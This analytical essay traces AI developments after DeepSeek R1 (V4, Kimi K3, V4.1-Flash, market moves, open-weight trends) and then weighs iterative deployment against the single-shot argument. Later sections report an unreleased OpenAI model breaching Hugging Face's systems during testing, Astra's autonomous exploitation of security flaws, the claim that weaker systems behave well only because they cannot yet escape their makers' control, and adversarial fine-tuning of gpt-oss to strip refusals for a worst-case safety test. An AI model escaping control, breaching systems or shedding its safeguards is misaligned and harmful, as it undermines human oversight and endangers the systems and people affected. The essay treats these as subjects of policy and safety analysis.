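DeepSeek never released an R2. From V3.1 on, it built reasoning into its general models, so the ability that had set R1 apart in January 2025 improved a little with each version.

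By then most casual users had lost interest. Siegler noted that a year after the DeepSeek app led the US App Store, it was outside the top 500 and ChatGPT was back in first place. No DeepSeek release up to August 2026 drew as many Bluesky posts in a week as the news of late January 2025.

### Why V4 left investors calm

On Friday 24 April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 and published its weights. V4 was the long-awaited successor to V3, the model underneath R1. The following Monday, the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets reached new highs on optimism about AI, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek's new AI model does not impress markets in fast-changing industry* (2026).

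Analysts quoted in that article thought investors had got used to cheap models from Chinese companies with limited access to chips. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said V4 had "followed a rather predictable path" and that share prices already allowed for new competitors. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors said the "wow factor" had come the year before. He was more interested in DeepSeek's decision to adapt V4 to run best on Huawei chips, which US export controls cannot keep out of China.

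The article attributes the earlier fall to three conditions that had since disappeared: high valuations of American technology companies, the belief that a few of them would stay dominant, and surprisingly good results from an almost unknown start-up. The high valuations had not really disappeared, since Nvidia had been worth 5 trillion dollars six months earlier and Asian markets were setting records that day. The article's claim is more convincing for the other two conditions. Investors also had a year of evidence that cheaper models had not reduced the demand for chips.

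V4 was also less impressive for its time than R1. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked V4 Pro among the leading open-weight models but not clearly ahead of Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. The calm in April could mean that investors had learned to expect such releases, or only that this one was unremarkable.

The smaller V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro left the preview stage in the summer. Shen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'*, collected enthusiastic posts from X, including one from a developer who had spent 31 cents on a day of work that cost 35 dollars with Kimi K3 and similarly priced models. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and a selection of admiring posts is weak evidence of how widely people noticed the model. V4 Pro had little time to attract attention, because DeepSeek (2026) announced its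 general release on 13 August and began sending all requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash 32 days later.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, but it received far less attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests, ranking third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot presented K3 as an open model but planned to release the weights later, whereas DeepSeek had published R1's on the first day.

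K3 was priced much closer to its American rivals than R1 had been. Taboga compares K3 with five other models in the table below. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and the last column gives the cost of running all the tests in the index.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Tokens per second | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
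| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, whereas R1's had cost a twenty-seventh of o1's. Running the tests on K3 cost only 29 per cent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete them, roughly twice the median for other models. K3 was also the slowest of the six models.

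Markets fell anyway. Taboga measures the change over two trading days, from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so their figures are for futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders bet on what the companies will be worth after listing. These markets are small, which makes their prices less reliable.

| Share or index | Change, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
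|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −6.5% |
| SOX (semiconductors) | −5.8% |
| Meta | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −4.6% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.1% |
| Amazon | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Tencent | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +3.9% |

The S&P 500 fell exactly as much as it had on 27 January 2025, and the Nasdaq 100 almost as much, but the losses of individual companies were very different. Nvidia fell about a quarter as much as it had then. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, fell furthest.

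Taboga explains the contrast by what investors learned from each release. R1 came with a claim about cost, which suggested that companies would need fewer chips. K3 came with no such claim and was mainly evidence that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices, which hurts companies that sell similar models. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they can earn money from them through their cloud services, phones, shops or social networks. Taboga calls these "complementary assets" and argues that they protect a company when its model becomes easy to replace.

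Taboga names three other events in the same two days that could have moved prices: the earnings season, a wider fall in the valuation of semiconductor companies, and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. He warns that the falls are not even an upper limit on K3's effect, because some of this news could have pushed prices up. TechTimes nevertheless attributed the losses to K3 alone in its 20 July headline, "Kimi K3 wipes $3.3 trillion from chip stocks".

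These events explain the losses at Nvidia and in the broad indices well, since K3 gave investors no particular reason to expect lower chip sales, but they explain Zhipu's loss much less well. Alibaba and Tencent also trade in Hong Kong and were exposed to the same war and market mood, yet each lost less than 2 per cent. The gap of more than 30 points must come from something specific to Zhipu, and K3 is the obvious candidate. The fall was probably also larger because Zhipu's shares had risen so high before peaking in June. Investors had paid a great deal for shares in the company with the leading open model, which was then overtaken.

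The American figures fit Taboga's explanation badly. Alphabet and Meta have some of the strongest complementary assets in the industry, yet both fell further than Nvidia and the futures on Anthropic, which depends on selling its models. He calls the evidence for American companies less straightforward and the whole explanation an interpretation.

Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity for them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 about a week after K3 and took first place on the index. Some commentators suspected that American laboratories hold back finished models to release in response to rivals, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

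Investors' calm about V4 in April left open whether experience had made them indifferent to Chinese releases. Their reaction within a day to K3, a model clearly near the frontier, showed that it had not, though experience may have changed which shares they sold.

### V4.1-Flash and the memory makers

In September 2026 DeepSeek caused a small version of the January 2025 reaction. DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1-Flash as having 552 billion parameters, with only 8 billion active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, needs a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory and an eighth of the solid-state storage that the previous generation's did. An agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step, so most of its input comes from this cache.

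DeepSeek's prices reflect the saving. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the model's off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are twice as high. R1 launched at $0.14, $0.55 and $2.19, so V4.1-Flash's off-peak price is a little over a quarter of R1's for output and about a forty-seventh for cached input.

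Investors drew the same kind of conclusion as in January 2025, this time about memory. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, South Korean makers of much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, each fell more than 3 per cent on 11 September, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s low-cost model deals fresh blow to rivals OpenAI, Z.AI*. In American trading the day before, SK Hynix had fallen as much as 5.8 per cent and Micron 5.3 per cent, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中美AI价格战加剧 DeepSeek推超低价模型*. MiniMax and Zhipu fell more than 8 per cent at one point. Fund managers quickly replied with the Jevons argument, and one told The Business Times that cheaper AI "could drive greater usage, offsetting efficiency gains".

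Both groups of shares were already falling for other reasons when DeepSeek's announcement added to the decline. Small investors in South Korea had sold more than 10 billion dollars' worth of Samsung and SK Hynix shares that month. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek调价引余震 智谱月内跌幅接近30%* (2026) reported that Zhipu was down almost 30 per cent for September by midday on the 10th. About three-quarters of the loss came before that day.

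The decline continued into October. By then Zhipu and MiniMax had lost a combined $150 billion in value from their peaks, and MiniMax had fallen below its IPO price, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Investors worried about a price war that Anthropic and OpenAI had joined, and about DeepSeek and Moonshot going public. Better and cheaper models from Zhipu and MiniMax did not lift their shares. The two companies' fall in value, which began around K3, was far deeper than Nvidia's over R1, but it was spread over months rather than concentrated in a single day.

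As with R1, outside observers were more cautious about V4.1-Flash than DeepSeek was in its charts. Franzen wrote that early independent tests pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 against 56.3 for Claude Opus 5. With search and code tools, both reached about 64, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* from the South Korean news site OhmyNews.

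Demand then exceeded DeepSeek's capacity, as it had in January 2025. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reported that the service went down for about five hours in the week before the October update. From 16 November, DeepSeek limited the length of conversations and the daily use of people with free accounts. The app had no limits in its first weeks as a mass product.

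DeepSeek also stopped relying on its founder's hedge fund for funding. It took outside investment for the first time in June 2026 and by October was raising about 100 billion yuan (14 billion dollars) ahead of a planned listing, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. By DeepSeek's own measurements, each Huawei chip produced about 42 per cent as many tokens as an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Deutsche Bank analysts estimated that DeepSeek could still earn a gross margin of about 80 per cent on these chips, but warned that other companies should treat the figure as a best case, according to UDN's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*.

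### OpenAI publishes weights again

On 27 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 an impressive model on X and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It is hard to tell how much R1 sped them up. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January. R1's effect on who could use o3-mini is clearer, since Altman promised the model to free users on 23 January, three days after DeepSeek put R1 in its free app. In February he said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning.

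In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different strategy, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. At the end of March he announced that an open-weight model would come within months. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

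OpenAI assumed that people with bad intentions would fine-tune the weights, so before the release it trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests. Then it used RL to make one version, which had access to a web browser, as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating a threat, and another as capable as possible at hacking challenges. Neither version did as well as OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but did not advance it substantially.

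This is a far more demanding test than anything DeepSeek published with R1, whose safety report appeared eight months after the weights. But it covered only two kinds of harm, and it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could get the model to do with the methods of mid-2025. The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass each time someone releases a stronger one, so a developer who relies on it can justify releasing steadily more capable models without any one of them standing out.

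Sherwood News describes gpt-oss as OpenAI following DeepSeek's lead, and Altman's remark eleven days after R1 makes that plausible. But R1 cannot explain all American open releases, since Google had started its open-weight Gemma family in early 2024. Taboga compares the later releases to how software companies came to accept open source. Microsoft, for example, was openly hostile at first but later supported the free operating system Linux on its cloud platform, where it could charge for the service. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

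### Open releases among Chinese companies

The change was larger in China, where most of the industry had kept its best models closed before R1 and some companies had defended the practice. According to Hugging Face, Baidu published nothing on the platform in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many as the year before. Moonshot also moved from mostly closed to open models. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was widely described as "another DeepSeek moment".

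Tencent first put DeepSeek's models into its own consumer products and only later published models of its own, mainly for video and 3D images, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Food-delivery and social media companies such as Meituan and Xiaohongshu began training models for their own businesses. After R1, Apache 2.0 became close to the default licence for Chinese open models, so companies no longer had to study a special licence for each one.

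In November 2026, Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only by monthly subscription, with no benchmark scores and no announced plan to release the weights. In August it had promised to publish the weights of the previous version, Qwen3.8-Max, which would have been the first open model in its top range. OhmyNews interpreted the subscription-only release as an attempt to tie customers to Alibaba's office and coding software. Tencent, by contrast, had published preview weights for its Hy4 model and said the final weights would follow. A company can open one model to win developers and keep the next one closed once it has something to charge for, so the spread of open weights in 2025 may not be permanent.

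### Open and closed use grew together

Open and closed models both gained traffic on OpenRouter after R1. Total weekly use rose from 0.53 to 58 trillion tokens by July 2026, while the share of closed models from the four leading American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) fell from 64 to 23 per cent.

Almost none of the shift away from the four laboratories happened in the first year. Between January 2025 and January 2026, their traffic grew about 14-fold and everyone else's about 15-fold, and the laboratories' share fell by 2 percentage points. In the next six months, their traffic grew 2.9-fold and everyone else's 15.6-fold. "Everyone else" includes some closed models from smaller companies, but open models account for much of the group's growth.

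Customers were slow to switch to open models even though they were cheaper. A study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, which Taboga cites, found that closed models still handled about 80 per cent of tokens. Closed models cost an average of 1.86 dollars per million tokens, against 0.23 for open models, which reached about 90 per cent of their performance. Customers were paying for reliability, for tools already set up around a model, and for a supplier they could hold to a contract. Some later decided that the saving was worth the trouble of switching. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

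In the second week of November 2026, V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than all models combined in the July week, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. A week later, DeepSeek had 53.5 per cent of the tokens among the ten most used models. Because OpenRouter's customers are not typical, these figures probably overstate DeepSeek's position in the overall market.

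### A turning point or a hiccup

In January 2026, several writers looked back on the year since R1. Hugging Face called R1 a turning point because it lowered three barriers. Teams could download and adapt advanced reasoning instead of developing it, and the MIT licence let companies put the model straight into their products. The third barrier was psychological, as Chinese companies stopped asking whether they could build such models and began asking how to build them well. Sherwood News wrote that the release "really did change everything", and Interconnected expected it to have lasting effects on open source and Chinese chip design.

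Siegler thought the "DeepSeek moment" had been "more of a hiccup". Nvidia had recovered, the large companies were still spending, and the app was no longer prominent. He compared the episode with Sputnik, arguing that the United States was already close to reaching space in 1957 and that the Soviet launch only spurred the country on.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Sherwood News also described how quickly the market recovered, and Siegler credited DeepSeek with helping China take the lead in open models. The sides differ mainly in what they compare the year with. Siegler compared it with the predictions of late January 2025 that American companies would cut their budgets and lose their customers, most of which did not come true. Hugging Face compared it with 2024, when open models were a sideline for the Chinese industry. Hugging Face also benefits when companies publish more open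 models, because it runs the website where they publish them.

Hugging Face's own figures complicate its case, because by mid-2025 developers had built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen and only about 6,000 on DeepSeek's. Developers mostly chose to adapt a line of models that Alibaba had begun releasing with open weights long before R1, independently of DeepSeek. R1's influence is easier to see in companies such as Baidu and Moonshot, which changed their policy within months of its release. The best evidence that customers were changing too is the fall in the American laboratories' share on OpenRouter, which came only after these retrospectives. That fall followed a series of cheap models from several Chinese companies, and it is an effect of R1 only to the extent that those companies would otherwise have kept their models closed.

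## What one abrupt release can show about gradual and sudden exposure

R1's release also bears on an older argument about how people should be introduced to new AI capabilities. OpenAI holds that companies should release models early and in steps, so everyone can learn from the weaker ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that practice on weaker models may not prepare anyone for the first system able to cause a catastrophe. R1's release was abrupt, widely known and irreversible, so it looks like a test of both views. How good a test it was depends on how sudden the release really was and what each side would have expected from it.

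### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argues for iterative deployment. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI expected such systems to speed up change everywhere and thought people would cope better if they arrived gradually. People could then see the benefits and faults for themselves, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low. Because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, OpenAI believed it would learn more from quickly releasing and correcting systems than from planning without that experience. It also wanted to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations.

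OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, ties the policy to a belief about progress. If AGI came in one leap, the only way to prepare would be to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, people can learn to make the next one safe by using the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from expecting a leap to expecting steps. It also called lessons from earlier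 models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2, objected that OpenAI had released it in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also thought the new post made the company more inclined to release a model unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger.

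Iterative deployment works only if capability rises in small enough steps and if what people learn from one model still holds for the next. The company must also control when the next step comes, which depends partly on its rivals.

### The single-shot premise

Yudkowsky made the opposing argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and he and Soares developed it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers usually get a new technology right by building it, watching it fail and trying again. That method doesn't work if a failure kills everyone. Eventually someone will run the first system strong enough to do that, and its makers must have got it right before then. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

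Tests on weaker systems help only if those systems resemble the dangerous one in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky expects many of the important problems to stay hidden until a system is already dangerous, because a weaker system may behave well only because it is too weak to escape its makers' control. The argument would hold even if progress were perfectly smooth, since some model would still be the first that could kill everyone.

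MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if there is a decent chance that a superintelligent system would cause human extinction, a developer should wait until it knows how to prevent that. OpenAI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn along the way.

The two sides disagree far less about R1 than about AGI. Supporters of iterative deployment would have expected people who knew o1-preview to understand R1 quickly and discover its faults with tolerable harm. People who accept the single-shot premise would also have expected little harm, because R1 was too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had also written that several other developers would reach a dangerous capability within about two years of the first, so a quick follower like DeepSeek fits his view too.

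### How sudden R1's capability was

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has a method for measuring sudden progress. It searched the history of technology for jumps and expressed each one as the number of years by which it ran ahead of the earlier trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the size of a jump is

jump = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

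where *y*₁ is the last record, set in year *t*₁, *y*₂ is the new record, set in year *t*₂, and *r* is the yearly rate of progress before the new record. In the project's own example, the last record was 600 units five years ago and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is worth 200 / 2 = 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers need at least two earlier records to establish a trend, and they call a jump substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of that trend. They subtract the time that has passed, so a long standstill followed by all the delayed progress at once does not count.

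AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one substantial jump. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of trend, and neither did image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition. The researchers looked for cases that seemed sudden, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

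The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it possible to apply the method to R1. The scores come from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Date | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7 to 139.7 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8 to 138.0 |
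| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 135.2 to 141.2 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out. R1 scored 2.95 points below o1, which was released 34 days earlier, so the jump is −2.95 / 14 − 34 / 365 = −0.30 years, which puts R1 about three and a half months behind the trend. AI Impacts would have calculated the rate only from models released before R1, but any rising trend gives a negative result because R1 did not set a record. R1 scored 4.1 points above o1-preview, which was released 130 days earlier. The trend would have added 5 points in that time.

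R1 did set a record among models with open weights. The previous best in Epoch's table was Microsoft's Phi-4, released 39 days earlier, which scored 130.8. The open-weight record had risen by 12.2 points a year from Meta's Llama 2-70B in July 2023 to Phi-4. R1 added 8.6 points, or about 0.70 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 39 days since Phi-4 leaves a jump of 0.60 years, or seven months. That is probably too high, because the table omits the December 2024 version of V3 and lists only an update from March 2025, which scored 136.5. If the December version had scored as high, R1's jump would shrink to two months.

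Two to seven months is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, but no AI release could reach that threshold, because ten years at this rate would be 122 points, about twice the gap between o1 and Dolly, a weak open model from 2023. For language models, it makes more sense to compare the jump with the few months that usually separate one record from the next.

### Price, access and attention

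We can apply the same method to price, although the earlier trend is less certain. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much as DeepSeek for output. Amodei guesses that the cost of training falls fourfold a year. If the price of a given ability had been falling at the same rate, a 27-fold cut would equal log 27 / log 4 = 2.4 years of decline. Subtracting the 46 days since OpenAI released the full o1 leaves a jump of about 2.3 years.

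That is the largest jump in these comparisons, but it depends entirely on choosing o1 as the previous record. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1 at a lower price. Epoch scores the January version of Google's model at 135.9, with an interval that overlaps R1's. If a customer considered the two models equally good, R1 did not set a price record.

Access is harder to measure, but Epoch's table shows how long people waited for open weights that matched the best closed model.

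| Closed model with the record score | Released | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | 497 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | R1 | 241 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | R1 | 130 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 220 days |

R1 followed o1-mini about as quickly as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose release caused no alarm, had followed GPT-4o. The confidence intervals are wide and some open models are missing from the table, so the waits could be off by months, but nothing in the data suggests that the wait before R1 was unusual. For most users, the larger change was a free service with a readable reasoning trace, for which no comparable scale exists. DeepSeek had already taken a step in that direction with R1-Lite-Preview.

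Attention rose most abruptly. By Sensor Tower's count, more than 80 per cent of the app's downloads up to 27 January came in the last 7 of its 17 days. The first ten days brought at most 2 per cent of the total per day on average, so the last week brought at least as many downloads as 40 days at that rate. This put the app at least 33 days ahead of its earlier pace, about twice its age. New apps rarely grow at a steady rate, so this estimate is rough, but it fits the Bluesky study, in which most groups were quiet until 27 January.

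A good part of that attention went to information that had been public since December, such as V3's training cost. AI Impacts would not call this delayed reaction a jump, because progress that arrives late and all at once only returns to the trend. But a month's worth of news in one weekend is still sudden for people who have to respond to it.

### R1 as a "punctuation event"

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* reaches a stronger conclusion than these figures support. The title refers to a theory in biology on which species stay much the same for long periods and then change rapidly. The paper divides the history of AI in the same way and calls R1 a "punctuation event". It defines such an event by the entropy of AI use,

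*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of use that goes to each kind of model in each setting. *H* is low when one kind dominates and high when use is spread evenly. A punctuation event occurs when *H* rises faster than some critical rate.

According to the paper, R1 pushed the rate far above the critical value. But the paper gives no critical value and no measurement of *H* for January 2025, and it leaves full calibration to future work. It proposes API traffic as a data source, so the OpenRouter shares that Taboga collected can be used for a crude estimate of *H*. In the week of R1's release, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 64 per cent of the traffic and everyone else had 36, which gives an *H* of 0.653. A year later the shares were 62 and 38, and *H* was almost unchanged at 0.664.

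By July 2026 the American share had fallen to 23 per cent, a much larger shift, yet *H* fell to 0.539. Entropy measures how evenly use is spread, so it can fall when use swings from one dominant group to another. Dividing use by individual model might give a different result, but with two groups the test does not detect the biggest change in the data.

The paper also dates the current period of AI from o1 in September 2024 and cites Epoch's finding that progress sped up in April 2024. Both came before R1, which suggests that the pace of capability progress changed in 2024 and that R1 made many more people notice.

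### Whether earlier releases had prepared people

The argument that R1 supports gradual release is based on how quickly people who knew the earlier models adapted. Specialists understood what R1 was within hours and published small reproductions within days. The Nasdaq 100 recovered about as quickly, and Italy's data protection authority acted against the app by the end of the month under an existing law. People who had followed AI least seemed most surprised.

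Specialists also have training, equipment and a professional reason to pay attention, so their quick response doesn't prove that earlier releases had prepared them. They had learned from OpenAI's staged release that reasoning models were possible and which family of methods worked. But the first groups to reproduce R1's training built on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had published outright, so their speed is better evidence for the value of earlier open weights than for that of staged release.

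Investors are a harder case for gradualism, because releasing information in steps does not prepare people who ignore the steps. DeepSeek's news reached them in stages over a month, much as iterative deployment recommends, but they did little until 27 January and then all reacted at once.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer example of learning from limited use. Employees trying a model built for long tasks ran into failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access. It says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

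Someone who accepts the single-shot premise could cite the same episode. A more capable model failed in ways the existing tests did not cover, and the company could correct this only because the failures were mild. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems that same summer. That model had no public users whom a staged release could have protected. Iterative deployment controls when customers get a model, but some of the danger arises while the developer is still testing it.

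### Whether a developer can keep to its own steps

R1 is a bigger problem for gradualism because of what it shows about competition. DeepSeek gave everyone, for free, much the same ability that OpenAI had been rationing to paying customers, and within three days Altman had promised free users a reasoning model too. OpenAI could still decide how fast to release its own models, but it no longer controlled how soon the public got a reasoning model. And because R1's weights were already public, no one could slow things down later by withdrawing them.

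Three months after R1, OpenAI made plans for a more dangerous version of this problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model with "High" capability in one of these fields needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

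Under a provision on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

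Suppose 100 people would misuse a model and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, most of the 90 can use that one. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent little harm, while its customers still put up with refusals and delays. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. The condition that a developer's safeguards stay stronger than its rival's keeps them from disappearing entirely, but it does not prevent this gradual decline.

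The framework does not mention DeepSeek, though it refers to the growing number of companies with frontier models and to "continual frontier AI proliferation". R1 would not have triggered the provision, because OpenAI did not consider even its own best models dangerous enough at the time. The provision is still good evidence on the narrower question, because in it a company committed to staged release said in advance that a rival's behaviour could change how much protection it required. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

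OpenAI's later conduct also shows that competition does not always override caution. After R1, OpenAI kept its best models closed and delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and early results from a model called Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A developer can apparently slow down when its own systems alarm it, even with rivals close behind. R1 suggests that slowing down will be harder when customers have just been offered something better for free.

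### Whether R1 was strong enough to matter

A third view is that R1's release is little evidence for either side because the model was too weak. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. R1 was slightly weaker than o1, so by that judgement releasing its weights without safeguards carried no risk of catastrophe. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which independently tested whether R1 could carry out dangerous tasks on its own, found it only marginally better than V3 and roughly level with the best models of September 2024.

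Later models are much more capable than R1. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* listed a best score of 173, compared with 139 for the original R1. It also reported that R1 completes tasks that take people 27 minutes about half the time, and that the best model does the same for tasks that take more than 17 hours.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Publishing the weights of such a model overnight would be a much closer test of sudden exposure than publishing R1's.

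This argument is convincing about catastrophe, but it doesn't justify dismissing R1 altogether. How long a rival takes to catch up, whether the public notices a release, and whether anyone can undo it do not depend on the model being dangerous. A harmless release is an unusually good source on those questions because people could learn from it without being harmed. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to eight months, as in most of Epoch's cases above, someone could publish a model with Astra's general score in the first half of 2027. But that score may be a poor guide to cyber skills, and the company that reaches it may choose not to publish its model.

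### How much the absence of a catastrophe proves

Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should move someone who is undecided. Call the claim that gradual exposure is enough to make powerful AI manageable G, and the claim that the single-shot premise is right S. Treat them, for simplicity, as the only two possibilities. The odds after an observation *E* are

*P*(G | *E*) / *P*(S | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | G) / *P*(*E* | S)] × [*P*(G) / *P*(S)]

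Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a supporter of G would have given "no catastrophe after R1" a probability of 0.99 and a supporter of S would have given it 0.95. Starting from even odds, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04, so the probability of G rises from 50 to 51 per cent. It would take 54 such releases, each independent of the others, to reach 90 per cent. Even 0.95 is probably too low for S, since someone who thinks R1 was below the dangerous level should also say 0.99, and then the odds do not change.

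A harmless outcome is weak evidence here because it was likely under both G and S. A catastrophe would have been much stronger evidence. It had a probability of 0.01 under G and 0.05 under S, so it would have lowered the probability of G from 50 to 17 per cent.

The observations that would separate the views are those on which supporters make different predictions. The table gives some examples, again with invented probabilities.

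| Observation | Probability if G | Probability if S | G after even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe after R1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% |
| People with earlier exposure adapt faster than similar people without it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
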